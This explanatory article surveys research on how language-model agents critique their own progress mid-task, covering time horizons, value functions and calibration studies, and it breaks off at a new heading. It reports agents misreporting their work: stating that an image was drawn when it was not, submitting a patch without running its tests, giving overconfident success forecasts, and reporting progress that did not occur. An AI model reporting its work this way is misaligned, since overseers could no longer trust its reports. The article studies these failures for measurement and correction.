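# Self-Critique During Long Agent Tasks: How a Language Model Can Judge Its Own Progress Before the Task Is Finished

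## What self-critique during a run is

A language-model agent is a large language model that works in steps. It chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a file, reads the result, and chooses again, until it declares the task finished or reaches its step limit. Self-critique during a run means that the agent, or another copy of the same model, assesses the work before the run ends. The assessment can be a probability of success, an estimate of how much work remains, or a diagnosis of a mistake. The aim is to correct mistakes before they ruin the run.

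Agents now take on tasks long enough for this to matter. The usual measure is the 50% time horizon from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, in human expert time, at which a model's predicted chance of success is one half. METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve of the model's success rate against those times to find the 50% point. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

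The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how uncertainty in human completion times affects METR's results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster.

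A model still fails about half the time on tasks at its horizon. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks with mixed results are the natural ones for mid-run correction, because the model can evidently do them but something goes wrong in particular runs.

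### A bug fix over one hundred steps

Suppose users of a calendar program report that an event they enter for 10:00 in India shows up at 10:30. An agent receives the report, a copy of the code and a limit of 100 steps. Part of its run might look like this.

| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the code for "offset" | Fourteen matches in three files |
| 9 | Write and run a test that enters an event for 10:00 Indian time | The test fails: the program returns 10:30 |
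| 15 | Edit the function that reads time zones, so that it keeps the half hour in India's +5:30 | File saved |
| 16 | Run the test | The test fails: 10:30 |
| 39 | Run the test after a fifth edit to the same function | The test fails: 10:30 |

The full record of a run is its trajectory: the task, then every action and observation in order. With g for the task, aₜ for the action at step t and oₜ for the observation that follows it, a run of n steps is

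τ = (g, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₙ, oₙ).

Just before the agent acts at step 40, only the first 39 steps exist. The task and those steps form a partial trajectory, written τ≤39, or τ≤t for the first t steps. The exact definition varies between papers. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) puts each observation before the action that responds to it, and *From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) counts the agent's written reasoning as part of the step.

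An agent that acts and observes without a separate step for judging its progress runs a plain action loop. At each step, it reads the record so far and picks a plausible next action. By step 40 the record consists largely of edits to one function, so a sixth edit seems plausible, and the agent may well continue this way to step 100 and submit a patch that doesn't fix the fault. Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) call this drift in *Steer, Don't Solve*. The coding agents they describe commit to a hypothesis too early, repeat commands that have already failed, and pursue the wrong subgoals.

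Suppose the agent stops at step 40 to consider whether the run is on course. In a useful critique, it would notice that the test has returned 10:30 after every edit, so five changes to the function have had no visible effect, and that no observation yet shows what the function itself returns. As a quick check, the agent prints the function's output and finds +5:30, which was correct all along. The bug is further on, in the code that saves events, which truncates the offset to whole hours. The critique used only facts already in the partial trajectory, and stopping changed only the question the agent was working on.

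The same stop can go badly. The critique might describe five edits as steady progress and recommend a sixth. Or, in a different run where the agent was one edit away from the fix, it might lead the agent to abandon a sound approach. An intervention is any change made to a run because of a critique, such as an inserted message, an undone step or a handover to another model. A recovery occurs when a run that would have failed succeeds after an intervention, and a disruption occurs when a run that would have succeeded fails after one. As Li and colleagues note, a run already headed for full marks can only keep its score or lose some of it, so a critic that interrupts good runs causes disruptions.

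A critique may contain two numbers that are easy to confuse: a completion estimate, which is how much of the task the agent judges to be done now, and a success forecast, which is the probability that the run will end in success. At step 40 the agent could reasonably claim to be well past halfway because it has written a test and most of a patch, but its chance of success is poor because the patch is in the wrong place. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) defines the forecast as the probability that an agent built on a given model succeeds at a task, conditional on the information available at that moment. That information may be the task description alone, a partial trajectory or a finished patch, so the same run can have many forecasts.

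Whatever produces the assessment is the critic. It may be the agent itself, a fresh copy of the same model, or a different model.

### Before an action, during the run, after the attempt

Critique can also come earlier or later than in the example. The agent can examine a command before executing it and perhaps replace it. After the attempt, it can review the whole trajectory and write down what to do differently next time. Critique during the run happens when some actions have already taken effect and the agent can still choose what to do next.

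*Learning from Trials and Errors* (2026), a system for agents that act in physical surroundings, makes the division explicit. The agent scores a possible action before taking it, then assesses it again once the result is visible, because an action that seemed good beforehand can fail on an unforeseen physical constraint. Even the visible result can be misleading, since an agent may successfully put an object into an easily reached compartment and find out later that this was the only space big enough for a larger object. The system therefore reviews its earlier actions when it reaches a milestone or fills its working memory.

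Most of the parts come from three earlier methods. The plain action loop in its familiar form comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which lets a model alternate between actions and written "thoughts". These thoughts change nothing in the environment but stay in the context for later steps. A thought may track progress, but the model doesn't have to write one that does at any particular point, and it frequently got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. How much the thoughts contributed is also doubtful. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traces the method's gains to the close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the task at hand. ReAct-style agents are still a standard baseline, though, and Li and colleagues use them as theirs.

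In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model draft an output, then criticise and revise it for up to four rounds. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average over seven tasks such as writing dialogue and speeding up code, but hardly at all on mathematics, where ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. The method works on a single finished draft that the model can reread in full and rewrite freely.

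*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) moved the critique to the end of an attempt. After a failure, the agent wrote a short lesson, then started again in a reset environment with the lesson in memory. In a simulated household, the agent solved 130 of 134 tasks over repeated trials. A simple rule could end an attempt early, for instance when the same action had brought the same response more than three times in a row, but the agent always had to start over.

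These methods could rely on a verdict and an outside check, but critique during the run usually has neither. In Reflexion, the model writes its lesson after the attempt has been judged a failure, whereas at step 40 of the bug fix there is no verdict yet. The agent's own test gives some evidence, but the agent often can't run the real check. Gandhi and colleagues, for example, evaluate agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, by running hidden tests on the submitted patch. Some of these test whether the reported bug is fixed, and others test whether the patch broke anything else. Ma and colleagues formally treat progress as a hidden variable during the run, with the only reward usually arriving at the end. Researchers disagree about whether a model can correct itself at all without such outside feedback.

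Outside a benchmark, the agent also lacks a reset that returns the environment to its starting state. The calendar agent might run a script that rewrites the times of every event in a live database, and learning a lesson for the next attempt would not restore the old times. *SAMULE* (2025), a method for training a model to write reflections, addresses a related case in which the agent may get only one try at a task. The agent can't wait until the end to reflect, so it has to decide during the interaction whether to do so. When a step can't be undone, the agent needs to check it before acting, because even a critique one step later is too late.

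### Two meanings of "recursive"

People use "recursive self-critique" for two different procedures. In one, the critic returns at intervals and reads its own earlier critiques along with the new steps. The critic that Gandhi and colleagues built works this way. It inspects the run every five or ten steps, and its input is the trajectory so far together with all the feedback it has given before. With an interval of ten, the critique after step 40 is

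c₄₀ = C(τ≤40, c₁₀, c₂₀, c₃₀),

where C is the critic. If the record outgrows what the model can read at once, the system keeps the beginning and the most recent steps and cuts from the middle. The history lets the critic notice that it recommended printing the function's output at step 20 and that the agent never did so. It also gives an early misreading a way to persist. A critic that blamed the time-zone function at step 10 will meet that opinion again at steps 20 and 30, perhaps with more confidence than the evidence deserves.

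"Recursive" can also mean a critique of a critique. The object of the second assessment is then the first one:

d₄₀ = C(τ≤40, c₄₀).

In the calendar example, the second assessment would check whether the test returned 10:30 after all five edits, and whether that means the fault is elsewhere. It might not, because the program could have been running an old copy of the file. A system can use either procedure alone or both together, and it can add a third layer, though each layer requires another call to a model and may introduce errors of its own.

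### Ranking runs and stating honest probabilities

Research on critics measures two separate qualities of a success forecast. The first is how well it separates runs that will succeed from runs that will fail. The standard measure of this is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen successful run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

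In this example, a critic forecasts the probability of success for five unfinished runs. It gives 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to the three that will succeed, and 0.6 and 0.3 to the two that will fail. There are six ways to pair a success with a failure, and the critic ranks five of them correctly. It gets the other pair wrong because it gives the success 0.4 and the failure 0.6. With success as the positive case, the AUROC is the fraction of pairs ranked correctly, counting ties as half, so here it is 5/6, or about 0.83. Only the order of the forecasts matters, so halving all five would not change the AUROC.

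A critic is well calibrated if its forecasts match how often runs succeed, so about 80% of the runs to which it gives an 80% chance should succeed. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the mean forecast and the observed success rate across groups of similar forecasts, weighted by group size. Suppose a critic gives 80% to ten runs, of which five succeed, and 40% to ten others, of which three succeed. The gaps are 0.30 and 0.10, and since the groups are the same size, the ECE is the simple average, 0.20.

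A critic can score perfectly on one measure and badly on the other. Eight of those twenty runs succeeded, so a critic that gave every run a 40% chance of success would have an ECE of zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and its estimates could not help anyone choose which run to interrupt. Another critic might give 95% to each of the eight successes and 90% to each of the twelve failures. Its AUROC would be 1, but its ECE would be 0.56, and anyone who trusted its estimates would let all twelve failures continue.

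Poor calibration is the easier fault to fix, if there is a record of past forecasts and outcomes. Kaddour and colleagues asked GPT-5.2-Codex for the chance that finished patches were correct, then rescaled its answers to match the actual results, which reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. This kind of rescaling keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it could not improve the AUROC, which was 0.58. With 100 tasks in the study, that is not clearly better than guessing.

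## Why progress is hard to judge before the end

"Progress" on an unfinished task can mean the share of the requirements currently met, which a completion estimate describes, or the probability of eventual success, which a success forecast describes. It can also mean the change in that probability from the latest step.

### Three quantities that come apart

The share of requirements is easy to compute once someone has listed them. *MAGMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act in physical surroundings, gives each task a fixed set of subgoals G and computes

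completion = |G⁺| / |G|,

where G⁺ is the set of subgoals that the agent has completed by the end. The same count works at any earlier step. It can be high in runs that fail. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) gives partial credit for subtasks of long command-line jobs. The best of 17 models passed only 28.3% of the tasks and the average was 6.4%, and agents often ran out of time after getting part of the way.

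The probability of success is a value function, a concept from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from rewards. In general, a value function gives the expected total of future rewards. If the only reward is Y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure at the end of the run, this expectation is a probability:

V(τ≤t) = Pr(Y = 1 | τ≤t, π, B − t).

Here π is the agent and B − t is the number of steps left in its budget. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang et al., 2026) uses this definition for coding agents. Because the formula includes π, the value depends on which agent continues the run. At step 40, the agent with the calendar bug may have little chance of success, while a stronger model could probably succeed from the same files.

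The contribution of step t is the difference it makes to the value:

Δₜ = V(τ≤t) − V(τ≤t−1).

If the environment is deterministic, this equals the action's advantage in the reinforcement learning sense. The contributions over a whole run add up to Y − V(τ≤0), so they total −0.40 for a failed run that began with a 40% chance of success, though some steps may have raised that chance.

Papers define "progress" differently. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance of success after an action its "promise" and uses "progress" for the action's contribution. In the paper's example, an agent that has to post a comment on a website must leave the page to log in. Going to the login page is necessary, even though it takes the agent away from its target and posts nothing.

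An example shows how much the three can differ. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, the agent gets each step right with probability 0.99, and any mistake causes the task to fail but goes unnoticed. The chance of success at the start is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. After 50 correct steps, it rises to 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61.

| Point in the run | Steps done | Probability of success | Change made by the last step |
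|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 0.37 | none yet |
| After 50 sound steps | 50% | 0.61 | +0.006 |
| After 49 sound steps and a fatal error | 50% | 0 | −0.60 |
| Ten steps after the error | 60% | 0 | 0 |

A correct step halfway through a task raises the chance of success so little that a critic could hardly notice the change, but a single error can reduce that chance to zero. After the error, the agent may continue to do competent work, and the share of steps completed keeps rising even though the task can no longer succeed.

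Real runs don't follow this model exactly. Agents repair many of their mistakes, but they also leave flaws behind that make later steps harder. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) therefore uses the product of the stage pass rates only as a baseline. If an agent passes one stage 90% of the time and the next 80% of the time, each from a clean start, it should pass both 72% of the time, and only a lower rate needs another explanation. The paper cites a coding benchmark on which agents score about 80% or more when they attempt milestones separately from clean copies of the code, but the best score in continuous work is 38.03%, a gap that compounding alone may partly explain.

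### What the agent can't see

A reward that arrives only at the end doesn't separate good steps from bad ones. *ANTE* (2026), a method that trains coding agents to predict the results of their commands, describes a successful run in which the agent added code at step 30 that broke two tests, then removed it at step 41. Both steps receive the same final reward. A critic that counted passing tests at step 35 would have scored the run as getting worse, even though it later succeeded.

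Parts of the environment are also hidden from the agent. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) sent four versions of a query to one web service, filtering by seniority and company size. The correct version returned 28,417 results. Writing "vice_president" instead of "vp" returned none, and using a hyphen instead of a comma in the size range returned 160,884, the same number as leaving out the size filter. All four replies had a success code and no error message. An agent that gets zero results can't tell whether no records match or the query was written in the wrong format.

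Agents handle such quiet failures much worse than loud ones. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), researchers put faults into the tools of agents built on six models, over 1,920 trials. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the right format. Even the lower figure overstates how well they detected wrong values, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. Prompting them to check after each call, the simplest kind of self-critique, did not close the gap.

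An agent can also run out of outside evidence. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes a GPT-5.6 Sol agent that had to reproduce an existing program and could check its work against 34 example outputs. After six hours it matched all 34 exactly. By that measure it was finished, but it passed only 706 of 949 hidden tests at 10.5 hours and 714 at 20 hours. It spent the time on test cases it had made up and stopped working on the features that still had failures. A separate run with several agents, which divided the work by feature, passed 143 of the 235 tests that the single agent still failed at the end, so many of those failures were within the model's ability.

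### Quiet errors and useful mistakes

A critic can miss errors and punish steps that the agent needed to take. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested process reward models, which score each step of a solution, on agents that analyse data by writing and running code. They found that the models had both faults.

In one case, the agent had to mark a 5.5 km risk zone around proposed roads on a map. The code ran and the agent reported that it had drawn the zone, but the zone was missing from the saved image. The reward model scored the step as correct because it had checked the code and the success message but not the image. In another case, the agent guessed a column name in an unfamiliar file and got an error. This is a normal way to learn what a file contains, and the researchers collected similar steps from runs that ended with the right answer. The reward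 models often gave these steps low scores, as though the run could no longer succeed.

Because of these faults, using a critic gave worse results than using none. The researchers had a model write 16 solutions to each problem in DABStep, a set of data-analysis tasks, and let a reward model choose one. Six existing reward models reached between 23.6% and 34.2% accuracy, whereas taking the most common answer reached 38.0%. Adding candidates could also lower accuracy. With the largest of the six reward models, it fell from 31.3% with 8 candidates to 29.1% with 16.

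Qiu and colleagues then trained a critic that can run its own code to check a step. It gives 1 for a correct step, 0 for an irrecoverable error and 0.5 for a mistake the agent can learn from. A version that only reasoned about the text reached 38.9%. Running code raised this to 39.8%, and adding the middle score raised it to 40.9%. These gains are small, and on a second benchmark of 78 tasks the critic beat an ordinary language-model judge by one task. Each check also used about three times as many tokens as a check by a reward model that only reads.

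*KnowCoder-A1* (2025), which trains agents to answer questions from a database, found a similar problem during training. It tested subtracting 0.2 from the reward whenever the agent queried something it had never seen in the data or sent a query that timed out. These penalties lowered final performance, even though both behaviors look like plain errors. The researchers suspect the penalties discouraged exploration that would eventually have led to correct answers.

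### Finding the true value afterwards

To test a critic, researchers need to know what the right judgment would have been. Checkable subgoals are the most direct way to establish this, but they measure only the share of requirements met, and they depend on someone having listed everything that matters. *ANTE* describes a run in which the patch passed every test for the reported bug but broke authentication for some users. The agent tried to run the authentication tests, couldn't get them to work, and submitted the patch anyway.

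If nobody has listed the subgoals, a simple substitute is to measure progress as a share of the finished run's length. By this measure, a run of 200 steps was half over at step 100. This only tracks elapsed work, so a failed run reaches 100% too. It also has no single correct value while the run is going. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, had three small models continue partly finished mathematical reasoning eight times from the same point. The continuations varied in length, so they gave different progress percentages for that point, which differed from their average by 2.7 to 6.5 percentage points, depending on the model.

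Rough estimates of how much work is done can still be useful for planning. *Models watching models* (Olickel, 2026) reports on 500 recorded runs at Southbridge, a company whose software runs long jobs with agents. Southbridge used JEV, a model that returns scores and choices instead of text, to read the runs. Adding JEV's readings to ordinary runtime counters reduced the error in predicted time by about 18% and in predicted spending by 19%. The readings depended heavily on how the question was worded. In the worst case, asking JEV three times to rate the same run's completeness from 1 to 100 gave 100, 100 and 1, while having it choose among written descriptions of the run's state gave 71.6, 70.6 and 68.8. This is a company's account of its own system, and it doesn't cover whether the runs would succeed.

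The probability of success needs a different method. Researchers restore the environment to its state after step t, let the agent continue many times, and count the successes. With n continuations, the standard error of the estimate is

√(V(1 − V)/n).

If the true chance of success from some point in a run is 0.5, an estimate of it has a standard error of 0.16 with 10 continuations and 0.05 with 100. The contribution of one step is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is larger, about 0.22 with 10 continuations per estimate and 0.07 with 100. Ten failures in a row don't prove that a run is lost, since an agent with a 26% chance of success would produce them about one time in twenty. An agent with a 3% chance would produce a hundred failures in a row about as often. Measuring 20 points of one run takes 200 continuations at 10 per point and 2,000 at 100 per point.

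Shen and colleagues reduced the computation needed by sampling unevenly. They ran eight continuations every five steps, or every ten after step 50, then searched between the points where the value fell most and raised the number of continuations there to 32. They still needed an average of 331 continuations per run, or 15,576 for 47 failed runs by an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B. Only 21 of their 150 tasks were suitable, because the agent almost always or almost never succeeded on most of the others. They also had to rebuild each state exactly, and could do so for only 74% of the runs they tried.

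A run can be lost early. The largest drop came at a median of 28% of the way through, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit. In one run, the agent was investigating a spacing bug in a plotting library. After it read the relevant code at step 5, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded. At step 6 it searched for a different part of the code, mistakenly thinking the spacing was handled there, and after that none of 32 continuations succeeded. The search itself was harmless, as the agent didn't edit anything until step 23. It kept working until step 57.

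In 30 of the 47 failed runs, no single drop accounted for half the loss, so there may be no one step where the run went wrong. Even when there is one, it is hard to find. In simulations based on the measured curves, the full procedure identified the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time. The procedure is more reliable for confirming that a run can no longer succeed. It takes far too much computation for a critic to use during a live run, so researchers also train models to predict the value.

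Judging in hindsight, by reading the whole trajectory and marking where the mistake was, takes much less work. Shen and colleagues had four OpenAI models do this, and only 7 of their 162 labels fell on the largest drop in value. At 64 of the 95 labelled steps that the researchers measured directly, the value didn't fall at all. The two newest judges also found a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. A human annotator flagged only one of the ten, but the value didn't fall at half of that annotator's labels that the researchers could check.

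This is weaker evidence against hindsight than it seems. With 16 continuations on each side of a label, the researchers could reliably detect only drops of about 0.3 or more, so some of the labelled steps may have done modest harm. The instructions also defined an error as a "state-changing" thought or action that was wrong given the evidence at the time, but 81% of the steps with the largest drop only read something. The judges may have applied that definition sensibly without looking for the steps with the largest drop.

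### What a judge gains from seeing the ending

Hindsight works better when the judge has to assess whether each action helped. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared six models as agents and as judges in ALFWorld, a simulated household with text commands. Three were decision models, including JEV, and three were general language models.

As agents, the models did badly when subgoals had to come in a fixed order. JEV completed 70.8% of tasks that involved placing two objects in any order, but only 14.7% when it had to clean, heat or cool an object before placing it. It often put the object down too soon. The researchers collected 116 situations in which the agent stood at the destination holding, say, a cold mug that it should have heated. JEV gave 63.8% of its probability to putting the object down and 14.6% to the actions that had to come first. When the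 researchers removed the placement from the goal, the probability of those required actions rose to 77.6%. JEV could identify the required step, but it favored the easier subgoal when the goal included both. A general reminder to consider dependencies changed the six models' success rates by −2.8 to +5.2 percentage points.

The researchers then had the same models judge recorded actions. They showed the judge either the trajectory up to the action or the whole trajectory, and asked it either whether the task would succeed or whether the action had helped. The first question corresponds to the value of a step, and the second corresponds roughly to its contribution.

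When the whole trajectory was visible, scores separated useful actions from useless ones only if the question was about the action's contribution. Over 462 trajectories, JEV's contribution scores averaged 0.66 for actions that achieved a subgoal and 0.30 for actions that changed nothing. When the question was whether the task would succeed, the averages were 0.63 and 0.58. All six models showed this pattern. The small gap in the success scores makes sense because a judge that has seen the ending knows the outcome, which is the same for every action in the run.

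One trajectory shows what the later steps add. The task was to put a heated mug in a cabinet, and the agent put it there cold, took it out again, heated it and put it back. JEV scored how much each action had helped:

| Action | Seeing only the run up to the action | Also seeing its immediate result | Seeing the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
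| Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

When JEV judged the run without seeing how it ended, it repeated the mistake it had made as an agent. Showing it the immediate result, which a critic in a live run would usually have, made it more confident that putting the cold mug away had helped. Showing it the full run corrected most of this error, but JEV still scored the premature placement higher than the walk to the microwave.

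JEV's scores were good enough for Liu and colleagues to use in training a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, adding them to the usual reward for success. When JEV saw the whole trajectory and answered the question about contribution, the trained model completed 82.9% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 72.8% for the baseline trained on the usual reward alone. JEV itself completed 42.9%. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, success rose from 56.8% to 71.4%. The choice of question mattered here too. When JEV was asked whether the task would succeed, the trained model completed only 69.3% of ALFWorld tasks, which was below the baseline. The baseline figures come from an earlier paper, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gains.

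Judgments made without seeing the ending also helped in training. They produced success rates of 78.3% and 79.0% on ALFWorld, depending on the question asked. The hindsight version scored higher, but the difference is within the variation between evaluation runs. Its lead was clearer on WebShop, where it reached 71.4%, compared with 66.6% and 67.7% for the judgments made without the ending. A partial trajectory therefore contains usable evidence about which actions help, at least in tasks of at most 30 actions. It is still unknown whether this applies to software work with hundreds of steps.

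Liu and colleagues consider their judges less suited to filtering actions during a run, when the outcome is still unknown. They suggest delaying scores or revising them as later steps arrive. A critic that runs every ten steps could do this for earlier steps. At step 40, it could judge step 20 using the steps that followed, but it would have no later steps to help it judge step 40.

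## How accurately models judge their own unfinished work

In several experiments in 2025 and 2026, researchers measured how well models judge their own unfinished work, mostly by asking them partway through a task to forecast their chance of success and comparing the forecast with the outcome. The forecasts were usually too high. On software tasks, they also did little to distinguish the runs that would succeed from those that would fail. Results were better in a simulated home where the agent could check the state of its task, although models there often reported progress that hadn't happened.

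### Doubt that falls on good and bad runs alike

Kaddour and colleagues took 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks whose solutions change 107 lines across four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of them, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% and Gemini 3 Pro solved 22%. For each run, a separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. This agent could read files and search the code but couldn't see test results.

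Before the run, this agent saw only the task and the code, and its average forecast was 70% for GPT, 64% for Claude and 99% for Gemini. After the run, it reviewed the finished patch, and the averages were 73% for GPT, 61% for Claude and 77% for Gemini. During the run, it read the trajectory up to 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, with a prompt to assess whether the approach was sound, whether the agent doing the task had found the root cause and whether that agent showed signs of confusion.

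| Model (true success rate) | Point in the run | Mean forecast | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | 25% | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| | 50% | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| | 75% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | 25% | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| | 50% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| | 75% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | 25% | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| | 50% | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
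| | 75% | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.21 |

All three models became less confident as the runs went on. The forecast of success dropped in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, a pattern the researchers call "cold feet". Most runs fail, so lower forecasts are closer to the truth on average, and the expected calibration error (ECE) shrank. The lower ECE alone doesn't show that the critic was learning from what it read.

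The forecasts mostly didn't distinguish runs that would succeed from runs that would fail. The average forecasts for the two groups stayed within 0.05 of each other, and Claude's forecasts fell slightly more in the successful runs (by 0.46) than in the failed ones (by 0.38).

Doubt of this kind is useless for deciding which runs to stop. Suppose a supervisor stops the 60 Claude runs with the lowest forecasts at the 75% mark. If the forecasts are unrelated to the outcomes, the supervisor would do just as well by choosing 60 runs at random. Either way, stopping them saves the last quarter of each run but loses about 16 of the 27 runs that would have succeeded, and the 40 that continue still succeed only 27% of the time.

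The sample is too small to rule out a modest ability to predict success. For forecasts made before the run, GPT's AUROC was 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.75) and Claude's was 0.64 (0.49 to 0.78). The mid-run figures are about as uncertain. With 22 successes and 78 failures, a standard approximation gives an interval of 0.50 to 0.78 for Gemini's 0.64. Gemini may therefore have had some ability to predict success from the halfway point on, and Claude's decline from 0.62 to 0.52 may be chance. A true AUROC of 0.8 or more at the last checkpoint would be hard to reconcile with any of the three models' results.

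### Which way confidence drifts

Confidence doesn't always fall during a run. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested ten model configurations from OpenAI and Anthropic on 499 SWE-bench Verified tasks. After every tool call, the agent estimated the probability that it would eventually succeed. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident.

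This is the reverse of what Claude Opus 4.5 did in the other study. The two studies used different models and tasks, but they also used different questions. Kaddour and colleagues gave a separate agent a list of things to consider that included signs of confusion, and a reader who looks for confusion in a long record will probably find some. The direction of the drift may therefore depend as much on the prompt as on the run.

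The Sonnet models' forecasts were most useful early in a run. Their confidence rose quickly in runs that would succeed and slowly in runs that would fail, so AUROC improved at first. Then confidence in the failing runs caught up, and AUROC dropped below its starting value. For most of the OpenAI models, AUROC improved steadily. But only four of the ten configurations (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning) ranked their runs significantly better after submitting than after the first tool call. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than the others.

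*Last Step Matters* (2026) also reports overconfidence. Halfway through the runs, mean confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. By the end, mean confidence had fallen to 65% and the ECE had dropped from 0.46 to 0.34. Confidence predicted failure poorly for much of the run, and its predictions improved sharply only near completion. The pattern was the same whether the researchers collected confidence alongside each tool call, after the model's reasoning but before the call, or through a separate request after each step.

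A model can also get a high AUROC without insight into the run. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) points out that confidence at a step can match the outcome because the task is easy, because this attempt is going well, or because the run is near its end. Being near the end is a surprisingly strong predictor because an agent stops when it succeeds but may continue to its step limit when it fails, so a late step probably belongs to a failed run.

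Hathidara tested how well the stated confidence of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and fairly old model, predicted success on recorded runs in three text environments. The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.52 in ALFWorld, 0.58 in TextWorld and 0.46 in WebShop. A formula that used only the step number and output length reached 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. Even the randomness of the model's word choices predicted success better than its stated confidence.

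In live runs on ALFWorld, Hathidara had the agent try each task several times, which made it possible to separate the difficulty of the task from the quality of the attempt. Over the first three steps, the untrained model ranked tasks well, with an AUROC of 0.83, but it was only a little better than guessing at ranking attempts at the same task, with an AUROC of 0.61 (interval 0.52 to 0.70). The ability to rank tasks can help a supervisor choose which ones to give the agent, but a critic deciding whether to interrupt needs to know whether the current attempt has gone wrong.

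The checkpoints in the study by Kaddour and colleagues avoid the problem with late steps because every run contributes one forecast at each checkpoint. But placing them requires the length of the finished run, which isn't available to a critic while the run is in progress. The study also has only one attempt per model at each task, so it can't separate the difficulty of the task from the quality of the attempt. Its AUROC figures may therefore overstate how much information the critic got from the trajectory.

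### Telling the reviewer to look for bugs

Part of the overconfidence seems to come from how reviewers read patches. In one run, the task was to add a dark-mode option to a web browser. Before any code existed, the agent forecast a 45% chance of success because the solution depended on the exact name of a setting it could not look up. After reading a tidy patch, the reviewer put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed. Across all three models (GPT, Gemini and Claude), forecasts made before the run ranked the tasks slightly better than reviews of finished patches did, although the differences were within the noise. Leniency towards a model's own work can't fully explain the overconfidence, because reviewers were also too optimistic about another model's patches.

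Kaddour and colleagues therefore tried a different prompt on the finished patches, instructing the reviewer to find problems, such as edge cases and gaps, and report them before giving a probability of success. One patch, which also failed, was supposed to make a library catalogue return an extra identifier. The ordinary reviewer judged the one-line addition sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer traced the data further, found that a later function would drop the new field, and gave it 25%.

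The new prompt lowered the forecasts of all three models, but they didn't all become better at telling good patches from bad ones.

| Model | Drop for correct patches | Drop for failing patches | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.58 → 0.55 | 0.42 → 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.51 → 0.57 | 0.66 → 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.55 → 0.64 | 0.37 → 0.24 |

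On the closer reading, GPT lowered its forecasts by the same amount for every patch. Its calibration improved only because its original forecasts were too high, and rescaling the ordinary reviewer's answers worked far better, at almost no cost. Gemini and Claude lowered their forecasts more for failing patches, as a useful critic should, but with so few successes the difference could be chance (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude). The closer reading averaged 23.4 steps and $0.52 per patch, compared with 12.7 steps and $0.23 for the ordinary review.

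All of this concerns finished patches. A bug-finding prompt might help a critic less in the middle of a run, when any trajectory has obvious faults because the work is incomplete. It could also push forecasts too low. Even without such a prompt, Claude's average forecast at the 75% mark was ten points below its true success rate.

### Progress that didn't happen

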